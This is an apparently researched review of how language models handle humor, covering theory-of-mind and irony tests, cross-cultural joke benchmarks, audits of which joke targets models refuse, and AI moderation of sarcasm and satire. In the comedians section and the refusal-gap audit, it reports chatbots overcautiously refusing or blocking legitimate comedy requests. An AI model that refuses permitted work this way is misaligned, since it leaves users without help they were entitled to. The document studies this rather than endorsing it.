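Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave five psychological tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each model took every test 15 times, in separate chats. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907. Everyone answered in their own words, so there were no options to exploit. The researchers also wrote new questions for the four tests whose questions were already public; the irony questions were not. Compared with people, the models scored as follows:

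| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting where someone with a false belief will look | same | same | same |
| Recognizing irony | higher | lower | lower |
| Working out what a hint is meant to achieve | higher | same | lower |
| Explaining lies, misunderstandings and other untrue remarks | higher | same | lower |
| Understanding a faux pas | lower | lower | higher |

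Of the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 recognized every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones. Llama 2 made mistakes on both kinds, so it was poor at telling them apart.

The faux pas results look odd because GPT-4, the best model on the other tests, scored below people, while the worst model scored above them. A faux pas is a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has put them up. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but it usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it had drawn the inference but hadn't committed to it in its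 earlier answers.

Llama 2's success was less impressive than it looked, because the expected answer was always no. A model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would get full marks. To check for this, the researchers wrote stories with three possible endings. In one story, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion, years after he was an awkward boy who wrote poetry. In the first ending, she tells him she remembers an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes that boy isn't there. In the second, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, and only this remark implies that she knows who he is.

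Both people's and GPT-4's answers about what the speaker knew changed with the ending. In 42 of the 90 cases where the remark gave no clue, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell. Llama 2's answers were about the same whether the remark gave no clue or implied that the speaker knew. Llama 2 also answered every time that somebody had said something offensive, even when the remark was harmless, such as a question about the bar.

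The original test therefore underrated GPT-4 and overrated Llama 2. GPT-4's answers changed with what the speaker appeared to know, which is better evidence of theory of mind than its score on irony. However, the follow-up used only six stories, and the remarks differed in wording as well as in what they implied, so the wording could still have helped GPT-4 answer correctly.

### Scores that rise together

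If understanding irony depends on theory of mind, models that are better at one should be better at the other. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested this on 48 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used 22 sets of questions on theory of mind and 16 on indirect language, including irony, sarcasm and the joke questions about Martha and the mime. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, averaged over its tokens, and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

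Accuracy on the two groups of tests had a correlation of 0.68, so the two scores share about 46% of their variance (0.68 squared).

A common cause, such as size or better training, could raise a model's scores on both theory of mind and indirect language. It could also be why HumorBench scores rise with scores on science questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore compared two ways of predicting a model's accuracy on indirect language. Both used the model's size class and whether it had received further training after learning to predict text. One added its average score on two tests of general language skill, which cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. The other added its average score on theory of mind and predicted accuracy better.

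This answers part of the objection, since general language skill and rough size don't explain the link. General reasoning still might, because this comparison didn't control for it. Most questions about beliefs and about indirect remarks also share a format, a short scene involving people followed by a choice of answers, while the grammar test compares single sentences. A model that is good at following stories would therefore score higher on both the belief and the indirect-remark questions. For technical reasons, the researchers also couldn't account for model family, so traits common to one developer's models could contribute to the link.

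Research suggests that general ability isn't the whole explanation in people. In a dissertation, Mayn found that logical reasoning and theory of mind both predict how well people work out what a speaker is referring to in a simple game, while working memory does not. The researchers whose questions Hu and colleagues used gave people eight hours of tests of indirect language. *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an early report on 376 of them, found three separate clusters of ability even after controlling for IQ. The final version, *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* (2025), covers 776 people and labels the clusters social conventions, intonation, and causal reasoning based on knowledge of the world. MIT News lists irony and indirect requests under social conventions. If models' abilities divide in a similar way, one average for all indirect language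 could hide a strong link with irony and a weak one with jokes, or the reverse.

### Switching units off

Size can't explain what happens inside a single model, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also intervened in 20 of the models. They borrowed the method from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing activity while people read two kinds of story. Both kinds involve out-of-date information, but only the first involves an out-of-date belief. In a story of the first kind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the reader must say where Tom will look. In one of the second kind, a bus company changes its timetable and the reader must say what the old printed schedule shows.

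The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 such items, modeled on stories from brain-scanning studies. They ran each one through a model and stopped just before the answer. At that point every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, and each position in the list counts as one unit. For each unit, they compared its values on the two kinds of story with a t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

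Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average values on stories that need theory of mind and on stories that don't, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stories. The researchers used a paired version of the test where each story had a matching partner. A t far from zero means the unit responds differently to the two kinds of story. The researchers selected the units with the largest differences, up to 1 percent of the total, set them to zero and retested the model. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that had shown the smallest differences.

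Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on theory of mind and on indirect language. The average effect on indirect language was 0.30 in the regression. If that figure is in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model that answered 70 percent of questions correctly would drop to about 63 percent, compared with about 65 percent if the control units were switched off instead. Most of the drop therefore came from disabling units of any kind, and only a small part was specific to the units selected for theory of mind.

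The average hides large differences between the sets of stories used to find the units. The table shows how much more accuracy fell with the selected units off than with the control units off, in log-odds, with 95 percent intervals:

| Stories used to find the units | Extra loss on theory of mind | Extra loss on indirect language |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in money games | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) |
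| False beliefs and unmet wishes | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| Intent to harm | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) |

The money games gave the clearest result. By the same conversion, a score of 70 percent on indirect language would fall to 57 percent with the selected units off and to 68 percent with the control units off. These stories were also unusually well matched. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. In one version, the question is what Ben believes about Nora, and in the other it is how much money he ends up with. Both versions tell the same story, so only the question and its answers could make a unit respond differently.

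The stories about irony and deceit had no such effect, though one would expect them to matter most for indirect language. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. The way they posed the question may explain it. After each of these stories, the model had to label a remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right label was always "deceitful" or "ironic" for one kind of story and "literal" or "meaningless" for the other, so the method may have selected units that prepare the label. Many of the selected units were in the models' last layers, which fits this explanation.

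Other results also weaken the case for a mechanism specific to minds. The researchers had predicted that performance would drop more on indirect language than on grammar and sentence inference, but the data didn't reliably show this. The units found with the money games, which had the strongest effect, also lowered scores on those basic language tests. In a further check on 13 models, switching off the selected units hurt performance on a puzzle about which box contains which object. For most sets of stories, performance fell most on this puzzle, while effects on analogies were smaller or less consistent. The units may therefore keep track of who or what is where, which a model needs for Tom's keys as well as for boxes. Such tracking could be part of theory of mind, but a model could do it without representing anybody's beliefs.

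The experiment also leaves out jokes. The researchers used only tests on which the model had beaten chance before it was damaged, and they listed these tests for each model. Hu and colleagues' irony questions are on the lists for 18 of the 20 models, but the joke questions are on none. So there is some evidence that models handle irony partly with units they also use for questions about belief, but no such evidence yet for jokes.

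### What such tests should measure

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because they mean different things by it. When a person infers a mental state from someone's actions, one can ask whether a model infers the same state, or whether it uses the same kind of computation to do so. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly compare models' answers with people's, while studies that deny it mostly try to show that the computation is different, so both can be right about the same model.

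They compare this to multiplication. A program could store the answer to every problem it has been given, and its developers could add the missing answer each time it failed. Its score would rise even though it never learned to multiply. Something similar can happen when a company trains its model on questions that critics have published. They therefore recommend testing models that no longer change, preferably open ones.

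Multiple-choice questions add their own shortcuts. For example, the right option may share more words with the story than the others do. Even a sound question can be answered correctly without reasoning about what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens.

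Researchers often alter a familiar test to check whether models have only memorized it. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she should believe what she sees, but earlier models still answered chocolate. Such failures don't prove that the models had only memorized the original, because when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories like this to 757 people, they also failed on half of the alterations, although models did worse. Someone can fail by overlooking that a transparent bag shows its contents, which isn't a mistake about beliefs, or by assuming that the writer wouldn't mention the label unless it mattered. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore want each test to include controls for these other demands and scores from people.

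Examining a model's internal units avoids some of these problems, but researchers still have to define theory of mind. The units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found depend on which stories they took to require it. If those stories also require keeping track of objects, the method will find units for that too.

Requiring a model to use the same computation as people also assumes that people always reason about minds when they understand irony. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that people may often use shortcuts instead. A parent who hears "Oh, it is so pleasant here" from the front seat probably recognizes the tone and the situation at once, without working out what the father believes. If so, a model that relies on familiar patterns resembles people in ordinary cases and should differ from them mainly in unfamiliar ones, such as the farmer praising the rain.

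How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman want simple, well-controlled questions for the scientific study of models, but accept that developers may need the hardest questions they can find to test a product that could harm its users. If a chatbot mistakes a desperate remark for a joke, the harm to the user is the same whether the error came from a long and confusing conversation or from a lack of theory of mind.

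## Audits of offense and cultural fit

A joke can fail in another country because listeners don't know what it refers to, or because they do know and think nobody should joke about it. A language model can likewise miss a reference or misjudge what people consider acceptable to joke about. Researchers test whether models know the references by asking them to explain jokes from a particular place. To find out what models treat as permissible, researchers run audits that count the jokes models refuse to write and record the kinds of people models make fun of.

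### Chinese jokes

In a joke from the Chinese forum Ruo Zhi Ba, Xiaoming gets hair extensions during the first lunar month and his uncle comes back to life. A Chinese superstition holds that cutting your hair in that month will kill your uncle, so making it longer ought to do the reverse. Someone who has never heard of the superstition can't work out what it is from the joke.

*Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 3,339 items built from jokes on this forum. Each item pairs a joke with an explanation by GPT-4o or by ERNIE 4 Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Five of the researchers, all native speakers, voted on whether each explanation fully covered the joke and rejected 56.5 percent of the explanations. The researchers then had ten models judge the same explanations.

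The models agreed with the researchers between 45 and 60 percent of the time, while three native speakers from outside the project averaged 78 percent on a sample of 200. Most of the explanations were bad, so a program that rejected every one would have scored 56.5 percent. When He and colleagues ran each model twice, once asking for just a verdict and once asking it to reason step by step, only four of the twenty results beat that figure.

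These scores are a weaker measure of knowledge about China than they seem. In one joke, a cannibal chef counting his ingredients remarks that there are plenty of adults but not many children. In Chinese, "there are plenty of adults" is also a common saying, used when asking for pardon, that means a great person is forgiving. The explanation GPT-4o had to judge praised the joke's mixture of horror and wit but didn't mention the saying. GPT-4o correctly rejected this explanation when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it identified the saying but still judged the explanation complete. The error evidently came from judging the explanation rather than from missing the reference. GPT-4o was generally lenient, accepting 80 percent of the bad explanations without reasoning and 85 percent with it.

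The models looked worse in a simpler comparison, in which six native speakers compared their explanations of the jokes with one researcher's. The speakers preferred GPT-4o's explanations only 6.2 percent of the time and ERNIE's 5.3 percent. GPT-4 had won about 32 percent of its comparisons on New Yorker captions, though with different judges and jokes. ERNIE's result also suggests that a model from a Chinese company isn't necessarily good at explaining Chinese jokes. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

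The models' accuracy also varied by type of joke. In a sample of 200, their bare verdicts were right 60 to 70 percent of the time on jokes about a situation, such as one in which a bailiff in the dock tells another bailiff that the suspect is right between them. On jokes that required cultural knowledge, they were right 42 to 63 percent of the time.

Recognizing a foreign joke is a weaker test. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Epprecht (2025) asked models to tell German and Japanese jokes from other text. The models did so well that Epprecht suspected they were recognizing the jokes' format, and added harder comparisons, including jokes rewritten to remove the humor.

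### Thirteen Arabic examples

Arabic speakers learn a standard form of the language for news and schooling but mostly talk in local dialects. A joke can therefore depend on which form a character uses. For example, a man in a joke might order coffee at a street stall in the Arabic of a news bulletin. Putting his order into dialect would keep its meaning but remove the joke.

A pilot study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* proposes testing models with pairs like this, which differ only in the feature that matters. The same method can test for knowledge that a joke takes for granted. In the joke about Xiaoming, one could change "first lunar month" to "sixth lunar month". The uncle's return would still be impossible, but nothing would explain it. A model that rates both versions equally funny because coming back to life is absurd has failed to recognize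 the superstition behind the original joke.

The pilot has only 13 examples, drawn from Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Tunisian and Iraqi Arabic, an average of fewer than three per dialect. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly failed on sarcasm, contrasts between formal and everyday speech, dialect words and cultural references. With so few examples, a couple of unusual jokes could produce any of these patterns, and the results can't be used to rank the models or the dialects. The researchers say the pilot is not a mature benchmark.

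Larger studies of Arabic that don't involve jokes found similar weaknesses. *Beyond Understanding* tested 22 models on figurative language. Their accuracy was about 4 percent lower on Arabic proverbs than on English ones, and about 10 percent lower on Egyptian idioms than on Arabic proverbs. It fell by 14 percent when the models had to use an expression appropriately rather than interpret it. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a test built on 6,942 scenes from everyday life. Every model did worse in dialect than in standard Arabic. The strongest could still interpret the customs but had trouble replying in the right dialect. So a model that understands a local joke could still be unable to tell one that sounds local.

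### Making pictures funnier

Roger Saumure, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, and his colleagues Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni noticed odd changes when they asked ChatGPT to make pictures "funnier". A white man driving a car, for example, became an obese man in oversized glasses. PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* describes their subsequent audit, published in 2025. Two assistants who didn't know what the researchers expected entered 150 descriptions of everyday activities, then asked for a funnier version of each picture. This produced 600 images, which the team coded for race, gender, age, body weight and poor eyesight.

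Older people, heavy people and people with poor eyesight appeared more often in the funnier versions, usually as caricatures. Women and racial minorities appeared less often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work had mostly found bias against those two groups. Saumure attributes the pattern to companies correcting hardest for the biases that attract political attention.

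The original pictures make this result harder to interpret. Only 9.8 percent of them showed women and none showed a heavy person, although about half of Americans are women and about three-quarters of American adults are overweight. Because there were no heavy people at the start, their number could only stay the same or rise. Asking for a different change, such as "more dramatic", would show whether the caricatures come from the request for humor or from any request to make an ordinary picture less ordinary. The audit also covered only one system.

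Appearing in fewer pictures could be good or bad for women and minorities. They avoided caricature, but they also disappeared from scenes of ordinary life in which nobody had to be the butt of the joke. Professional comedians have made much the same complaint about text.

### Twenty comedians

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held three-hour workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians, at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. The comedians wrote with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes, filled out questionnaires and then discussed the experience in groups. The chatbots averaged 54.6 on a 100-point index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

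Many of the comedians found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or the outline of a scene, but said they had to supply the jokes themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". These judgments are harsher than the blind ratings in which ordinary people preferred ChatGPT's jokes to jokes written by other people. Comedians need material worth performing, and they had just struggled to steer the tool they were judging. They were probably not hostile from the start, since Mirowski and colleagues recruited only comedians who already used AI.

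The comedians also objected to the chatbots' refusals. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about maintaining a respectful and inclusive environment. Another asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. A third couldn't use the words "white supremacy" or "terrorist" in material about racism. A fourth writes dark comedy, and the chatbot apparently took it for a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping. Several argued that such filters silence the minorities they are meant to protect.

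Missing cultural references made this worse. When one comedian switched the conversation to Indian languages, the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi, a problem that removing the filters would not have fixed.

The workshops recorded what experienced users noticed but did not measure how often it happened. The two monologues also came from different requests, since one was about a group and the other was in the voice of a group member. To show that the group itself made the difference, a study had to keep the request the same and change only the group.

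### Swapping the speaker and the target

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used 80 joke requests in which they could change the teller and the target. Half asked for something harmless, such as a lighthearted joke about a person's approach to problem-solving, and half for something malicious. The researchers filled in pairs from 33 identities, including religions, nationalities, races and professions, and sent 48,400 of these requests to five models. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply supplied the joke.

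One request was for a joke in which an Asian person attacks a white person for being stupid. A model obliged with an old one about a man who stares at a can of orange juice because the label says "concentrate". When Kim and colleagues swapped the two identities, they got a refusal. Their measure of this imbalance is the difference between the two refusal rates:

gap = |R(A about B) − R(B about A)|

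Here R(A about B) is the share of requests that the model refuses when a member of group A jokes about a member of group B. If a model refused 60 of the 80 requests in one direction and 20 in the other, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The table shows how much more often each model refused the joke described than the same joke with the roles reversed, in percentage points:

| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
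|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 68 | 59 | 61 | 28 | 4 |
| Able-bodied person about a disabled one | 50 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 10 |
| White person about a Black one | 16 | 44 | 44 | 34 | 25 |
| American about a Yemeni | 46 | 24 | 29 | 35 | 5 |
| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31 | 15 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Skinny person about a fat one | 28 | 44 | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| Teenager about a senior citizen | 31 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 1 |

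These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical difference. Each figure rests on only 80 requests in each direction, and some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the direction is consistent. On average, the models other than Grok refused 71 percent of requests for jokes by Americans about Chinese people and 41 percent for the reverse. They refused 73 percent of requests for jokes by Christians about Muslims and 60 percent for the reverse.

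In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave models a finished joke, told them who had said it to whom, and asked whether the speaker meant well. Even when the joke mentioned no group, the models judged the speaker malicious 46 percent of the time if an able-bodied person was joking to a disabled person, compared with 21 percent if the disabled person was speaking. They rarely chose "uncertain", although they had no other information about either person.

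The imbalance grew when the joke insulted a third group. When a white person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, the models called it malicious 73 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when the speaker and listener were reversed. Kim and colleagues regard this as the clearest sign that models react to labels, since neither person belongs to the group in the joke. But the swap also changes who is mocking Chinese people, which might reasonably affect whether the joke is judged malicious. Keeping the speaker the same and changing only the listener would separate the two explanations.

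### How training could produce both patterns

Saumure's audit and Kim and colleagues' appear to disagree about old and heavy people. The image system in Saumure's audit made them the target of the joke, while most of the text models in the other audit tended to protect them from teenagers and skinny people. The requests may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues named the target every time, so a model could refuse to joke about that group. Saumure's assistants asked only for something funnier and left the choice of target to the system.

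A model learns about humor from text full of jokes, many of which have stock targets. Developers then train it to refuse or soften jokes that their guidelines and raters consider offensive. This makes some targets less likely but doesn't teach the model new ways to be funny. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a foreigner, a woman, an old man or a fat man as a comic figure, and safety training cuts the weight of the first two to a tenth while leaving the others alone. Because the probabilities must still add up to 100 percent, the foreigner and the woman each fall from 25 percent to about 5 percent, and the old man and the fat man each rise to about 45 percent. The share of jokes about old and fat men almost doubles, although nobody trained the model to make them.

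The same process could produce the comedians' bland material, since a joke that offends no rater is usually tame. It would also fit the Cards Against Humanity results, in which models avoided cards about identity and politics, and most models favored cards about bodies.

Some evidence suggests that models fall back on stock targets. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) had six open models complete 10,000 joke set-ups from Reddit. They chose set-ups that contained no stereotypes but whose original punchlines did. Software classified more than half of the models' versions as stereotyped. A program trained on Reddit votes then picked the funniest version of each joke. Among the winning versions, the average score was 0.83 for those without a stereotype and 0.89 for those with a strong one. A developer who selects jokes by such a score would therefore get more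 stereotypes without intending to.

Telling models to avoid being offensive helped only somewhat. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61 to 52 percent for one model and from 61 to 44 percent for another, while the share labeled toxic fell by only one or two percentage points. These labels are rough. In a related test on satirical headlines, the language model that judged toxicity also labeled more than 80 percent of the original, serious headlines toxic. Human ratings in that test showed the same pattern as the software, but there were few of them. Of GPT-4's headlines, 8 of the 39 that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the 55 that they didn't find funny.

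Grok's results also suggest that refusals are a separate layer on top of what a model has learned about people. Grok refused about equally in both directions for most pairs, but it was roughly as one-sided as the other models when judging a speaker's intentions. Kim and colleagues used a different version of Grok for that task, so the comparison is imperfect.

None of these studies tested the explanation directly. It may not apply to Saumure's images, because the caricatures seemed to come mainly from DALL-E, the separate model that drew the pictures from ChatGPT's descriptions. A direct test would ask one model for jokes before and after its safety training, without naming a target, and count how often each target appeared.

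### Whose norms should a model follow?

The 68-point gap between jokes about the poor and jokes about the wealthy could be a fault or a success, depending on the norm applied. Kim and colleagues think a model should refuse malicious jokes in both directions. Many comedians distinguish "punching up" at the powerful from "punching down" at the weak, and consider only the second wrong. By their standard, a model that lets a janitor mock a lawyer but not the reverse follows a norm of comedy. Harmless requests are a better test, because neither view gives a reason to refuse them. Kim and colleagues' main results combine harmless and malicious requests, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

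One reason for caution is that ridicule can make contempt for a group seem normal, and people can excuse it as just a joke. The harm is often implicit, which makes it hard to screen for. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 3,000 texts, 6,000 images and 1,200 videos, in English and Arabic, to test whether models can detect implicitly harmful humor. Chatbots also know less about their audience than comedians do. A comedian can see the audience and apologize to it, while a chatbot serves people in many countries and can't tell where its jokes will end up. It also can't check who is asking, so if it wrote jokes about disabled people only for disabled users, anyone could get them by claiming to be disabled.

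Mirowski and colleagues favor looser filters, but they also argue that audiences accept some offensive jokes because the comedian belongs to the group being joked about and takes responsibility for the joke. A model can do neither, so people might object to its use of a reclaimed slur even if it understood the context perfectly.

The comedians objected that a filter is applied to the words without information about who will say them to whom. The monologue about Asian women would have come across differently from an Asian woman on stage than from a stranger online, but the chatbot treated the request as a risk regardless of who would perform it. Comedians also edit their work, and a draft that is too cruel to perform may lead to one that isn't. A chatbot that refuses to write the first draft interrupts this process.

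A cautious standard isn't neutral, either. Developers commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Mirowski and colleagues point out that societies disagree about what is harmless. Several of the comedians thought the chatbots followed Western norms. Other restrictions may come from governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models that refuse to criticize politicians may be spreading particular governments' censorship to users elsewhere. The warning is about political criticism in general, but an auditor could test whether jokes get the same treatment by using Kim and colleagues' method and requesting the same joke about the leaders of a dozen countries.

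Mirowski and colleagues propose letting communities train models on their own feedback and norms, and letting performers set the filters. This would suit a comedy troupe that agrees on what is acceptable. It is harder to apply to a country or a religion, where people disagree about who may joke about whom and the majority could set rules that silence everyone else. One of the comedians also asked whether a model should be able to reproduce a Black comic voice at all, since anybody could then use it.

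## How deployed systems handle sarcasm and satire

Moderation systems on social networks have to judge jokes that people have already posted. If a system mistakes a joke for a threat, the writer can lose an account or even spend a night in jail, and if it mistakes abuse for a joke, the abuse stays up. Platforms publish little about these errors, so most of the evidence comes from appeals, outside tests and news reports.

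### How a post gets a score

Automated moderation often relies on a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, usually as a score between 0 and 1. The platform chooses a threshold and acts on posts that score above it, for example by removing them or sending them to a human reviewer. Some newer systems are language models that receive a written policy along with the post. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes one, Google's ShieldGemma, which answers whether the post breaks the policy. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes", and a score above 0.5 counts as a violation.

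A *false positive* is a harmless post that the system treats as harmful. Raising the threshold score for flagging posts reduces false positives but lets more harmful posts through. Changing the threshold can't fix every mistake. Suppose two people write "I'm going to kill you," one to a friend who spoiled the ending of a film and the other to a former partner. A system that sees only the words gives both messages the same score, so it has to flag both or neither.

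Systems that judge a post by its words make two kinds of error with sarcasm. They miss insults written as praise because the words are approving, and they flag affectionate insults between friends because the words are hostile. To tell what the writer means, a system needs information about who is talking to whom and what has just happened, and much of that isn't in the post.

### A detector for sarcasm

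The detector in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* tries to measure the mismatch between words and situation. It uses a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to answer four separate questions about a text:

1. How positive is the literal meaning, from −1 to 1?
2. In what situation would someone probably say this?
3. How would people normally judge that situation, from −1 to 1?
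4. How well does the text fit a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1?

The program then subtracts the expected judgment, E, from the literal meaning, M:

D = M − E

A simple statistical model combines the gap between the sentiment score of the words and the rating people would give the situation, whether the two have opposite signs, and the intention score. Suppose a picnic guest says "Lovely day for it" in the hail. If the words score 0.8 and people would rate a picnic in the hail at −0.7, the gap is 1.5 and the signs are opposite, which strongly suggests sarcasm.

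But the detector receives only the text, so it has to infer the situation without any information about the hail. The natural inference from "Lovely day for it" is a sunny day. One of the detector's actual failures fits this pattern. For the sarcastic forum comment "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness," it scored both the literal meaning and the expected judgment at 0.8, found no gap, and scored sarcastic intention at only 0.1.

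The detector was right 75.0 percent of the time on average across two collections of online debate posts and one of tweets. GPT-4.1-mini, when simply asked whether each text was sarcastic, was right 73.1 percent of the time. All the scores on one debate collection are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 texts. If so, the detector's lead there, 74.5 to 72.5 percent, amounts to four texts. The detector's final stage had also learned from labeled examples in each collection, which the plain model had not seen. The detector took 7.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.9 for the plain model, which is a lot of extra processing time for so small a gain on a platform with millions of posts.

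Removing the intention score reduced the detector's accuracy more than removing any other part tested, which fits the link between irony and theory of mind in people. A gap between words and norm isn't enough to identify sarcasm, because sincere remarks can have one too. When a forum user apologized for butting in to correct someone, the detector found a gap of 0.5 but little sign of sarcastic intention, and correctly judged the apology sincere.

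### Abuse and banter on YouTube

Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested three general-purpose models on 5,080 YouTube comments. The comments came from four videos, chosen because more than a fifth of the comments in a first sample were abusive. Two people labeled 1,334 comments harmful and 3,746 harmless. Each model saw one comment at a time and answered 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
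|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged | 84.1% | 87.5% | 72.0% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 3.8% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of flags that were right | 88.7% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

The models flagged some harmless sarcasm and jokes and missed some abusive ones. All three flagged "Y'all are so toxic", which the human reviewers thought harmless. Claude often flagged sarcastic remarks and exaggerated criticism that weren't meant to hurt anyone, but it missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which uses the asylum in the Batman comics to call the video's creator insane. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", which contains no abusive words but is cruel because the writer is smiling about someone being in the hospital.

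Only 12 harmless comments were flagged as harmful by all three models, so a platform could avoid most false positives by removing a comment only when all three flagged it. But it would then miss every harmful comment that any one of them missed. Claude alone missed 373, or 28 percent of the total.

Muminovic names sarcasm as a persistent weakness but doesn't count the errors it caused, so we can't tell from the table how much worse the models are at sarcasm than at plain abuse. Muminovic was also one of the two people who labeled the comments. They had similar cultural backgrounds and may have missed some jokes. All three models are well behind the best models of 2026. A newer model might recognize Arkham more reliably, but it would still lack the rest of the conversation unless the platform supplied it.

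### Satire that Meta removed

Platforms have access to the conversation around a post, its picture and the account that posted it, yet they still remove satire. The Oversight Board's decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts describe several such mistakes. The Board picks a few cases from a great many appeals, so its decisions can't show how often Meta gets satire wrong, but some explain how a mistake happened.

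The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* case began in December 2020, when an American Facebook user adapted a popular cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the man's face. The label on one button dismissed the Armenian genocide as a lie, and the other button read "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." The joke is that nobody can consistently hold both positions, since saying the Armenians deserved the killings means admitting that they happened.

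In this case, human moderators made the mistake. One decided that the meme was hate speech and another that it mocked victims, and Facebook removed it for the second reason. When the user appealed, Facebook switched to the hate-speech rule without telling the user. Facebook argued that the second button called Armenians criminals and that the sweating man could be either condemning or embracing the two statements.

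A majority of the Board disagreed, because people use this cartoon to expose contradictions, not to endorse the options. The user had also put a "thinking face" emoji above it, which people often use sarcastically. A minority still thought the user's intention was unclear. A moderator who had never seen the format would have had even less evidence of that intention. The Board also doubted that Facebook's moderators had enough time to deal with satire.

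Facebook's hate-speech rules once included an exception for humor. The company dropped it after a civil rights audit in 2020 and told the Board that it couldn't apply a definition of what people find funny at its scale. This is reasonable, since people agree so little about what is funny. Facebook kept a narrower exception for satire, which depends on whether a post criticizes someone, but didn't publish it. The Board asked Facebook to publish the exception and let users invoke it. Meta later agreed to let people state in an appeal that an exception applies, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*. This gives reviewers some of the missing information about intent, although someone who posted sincere hatred can also call it satire.

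The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which Meta's software repeated a human reviewer's mistake. The cartoon imitated the crest of Colombia's national police, but its three officers held batons over their heads and appeared to be beating someone. The reviewer wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images. Meta's software compares new posts with the images in the bank and removes any that match, without interpreting them, so it removed the cartoon wherever it appeared.

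Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, according to the Oversight Board. That 98 percent success rate isn't the error rate of Meta's image banks, because all the appeals concerned the same picture. The picture stayed in the bank even though human reviewers kept overruling the software. Nobody had connected the results of appeals to the system that made the removals. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only when the case reached the Board. It has since begun testing a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of repeated false positives, as Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports.

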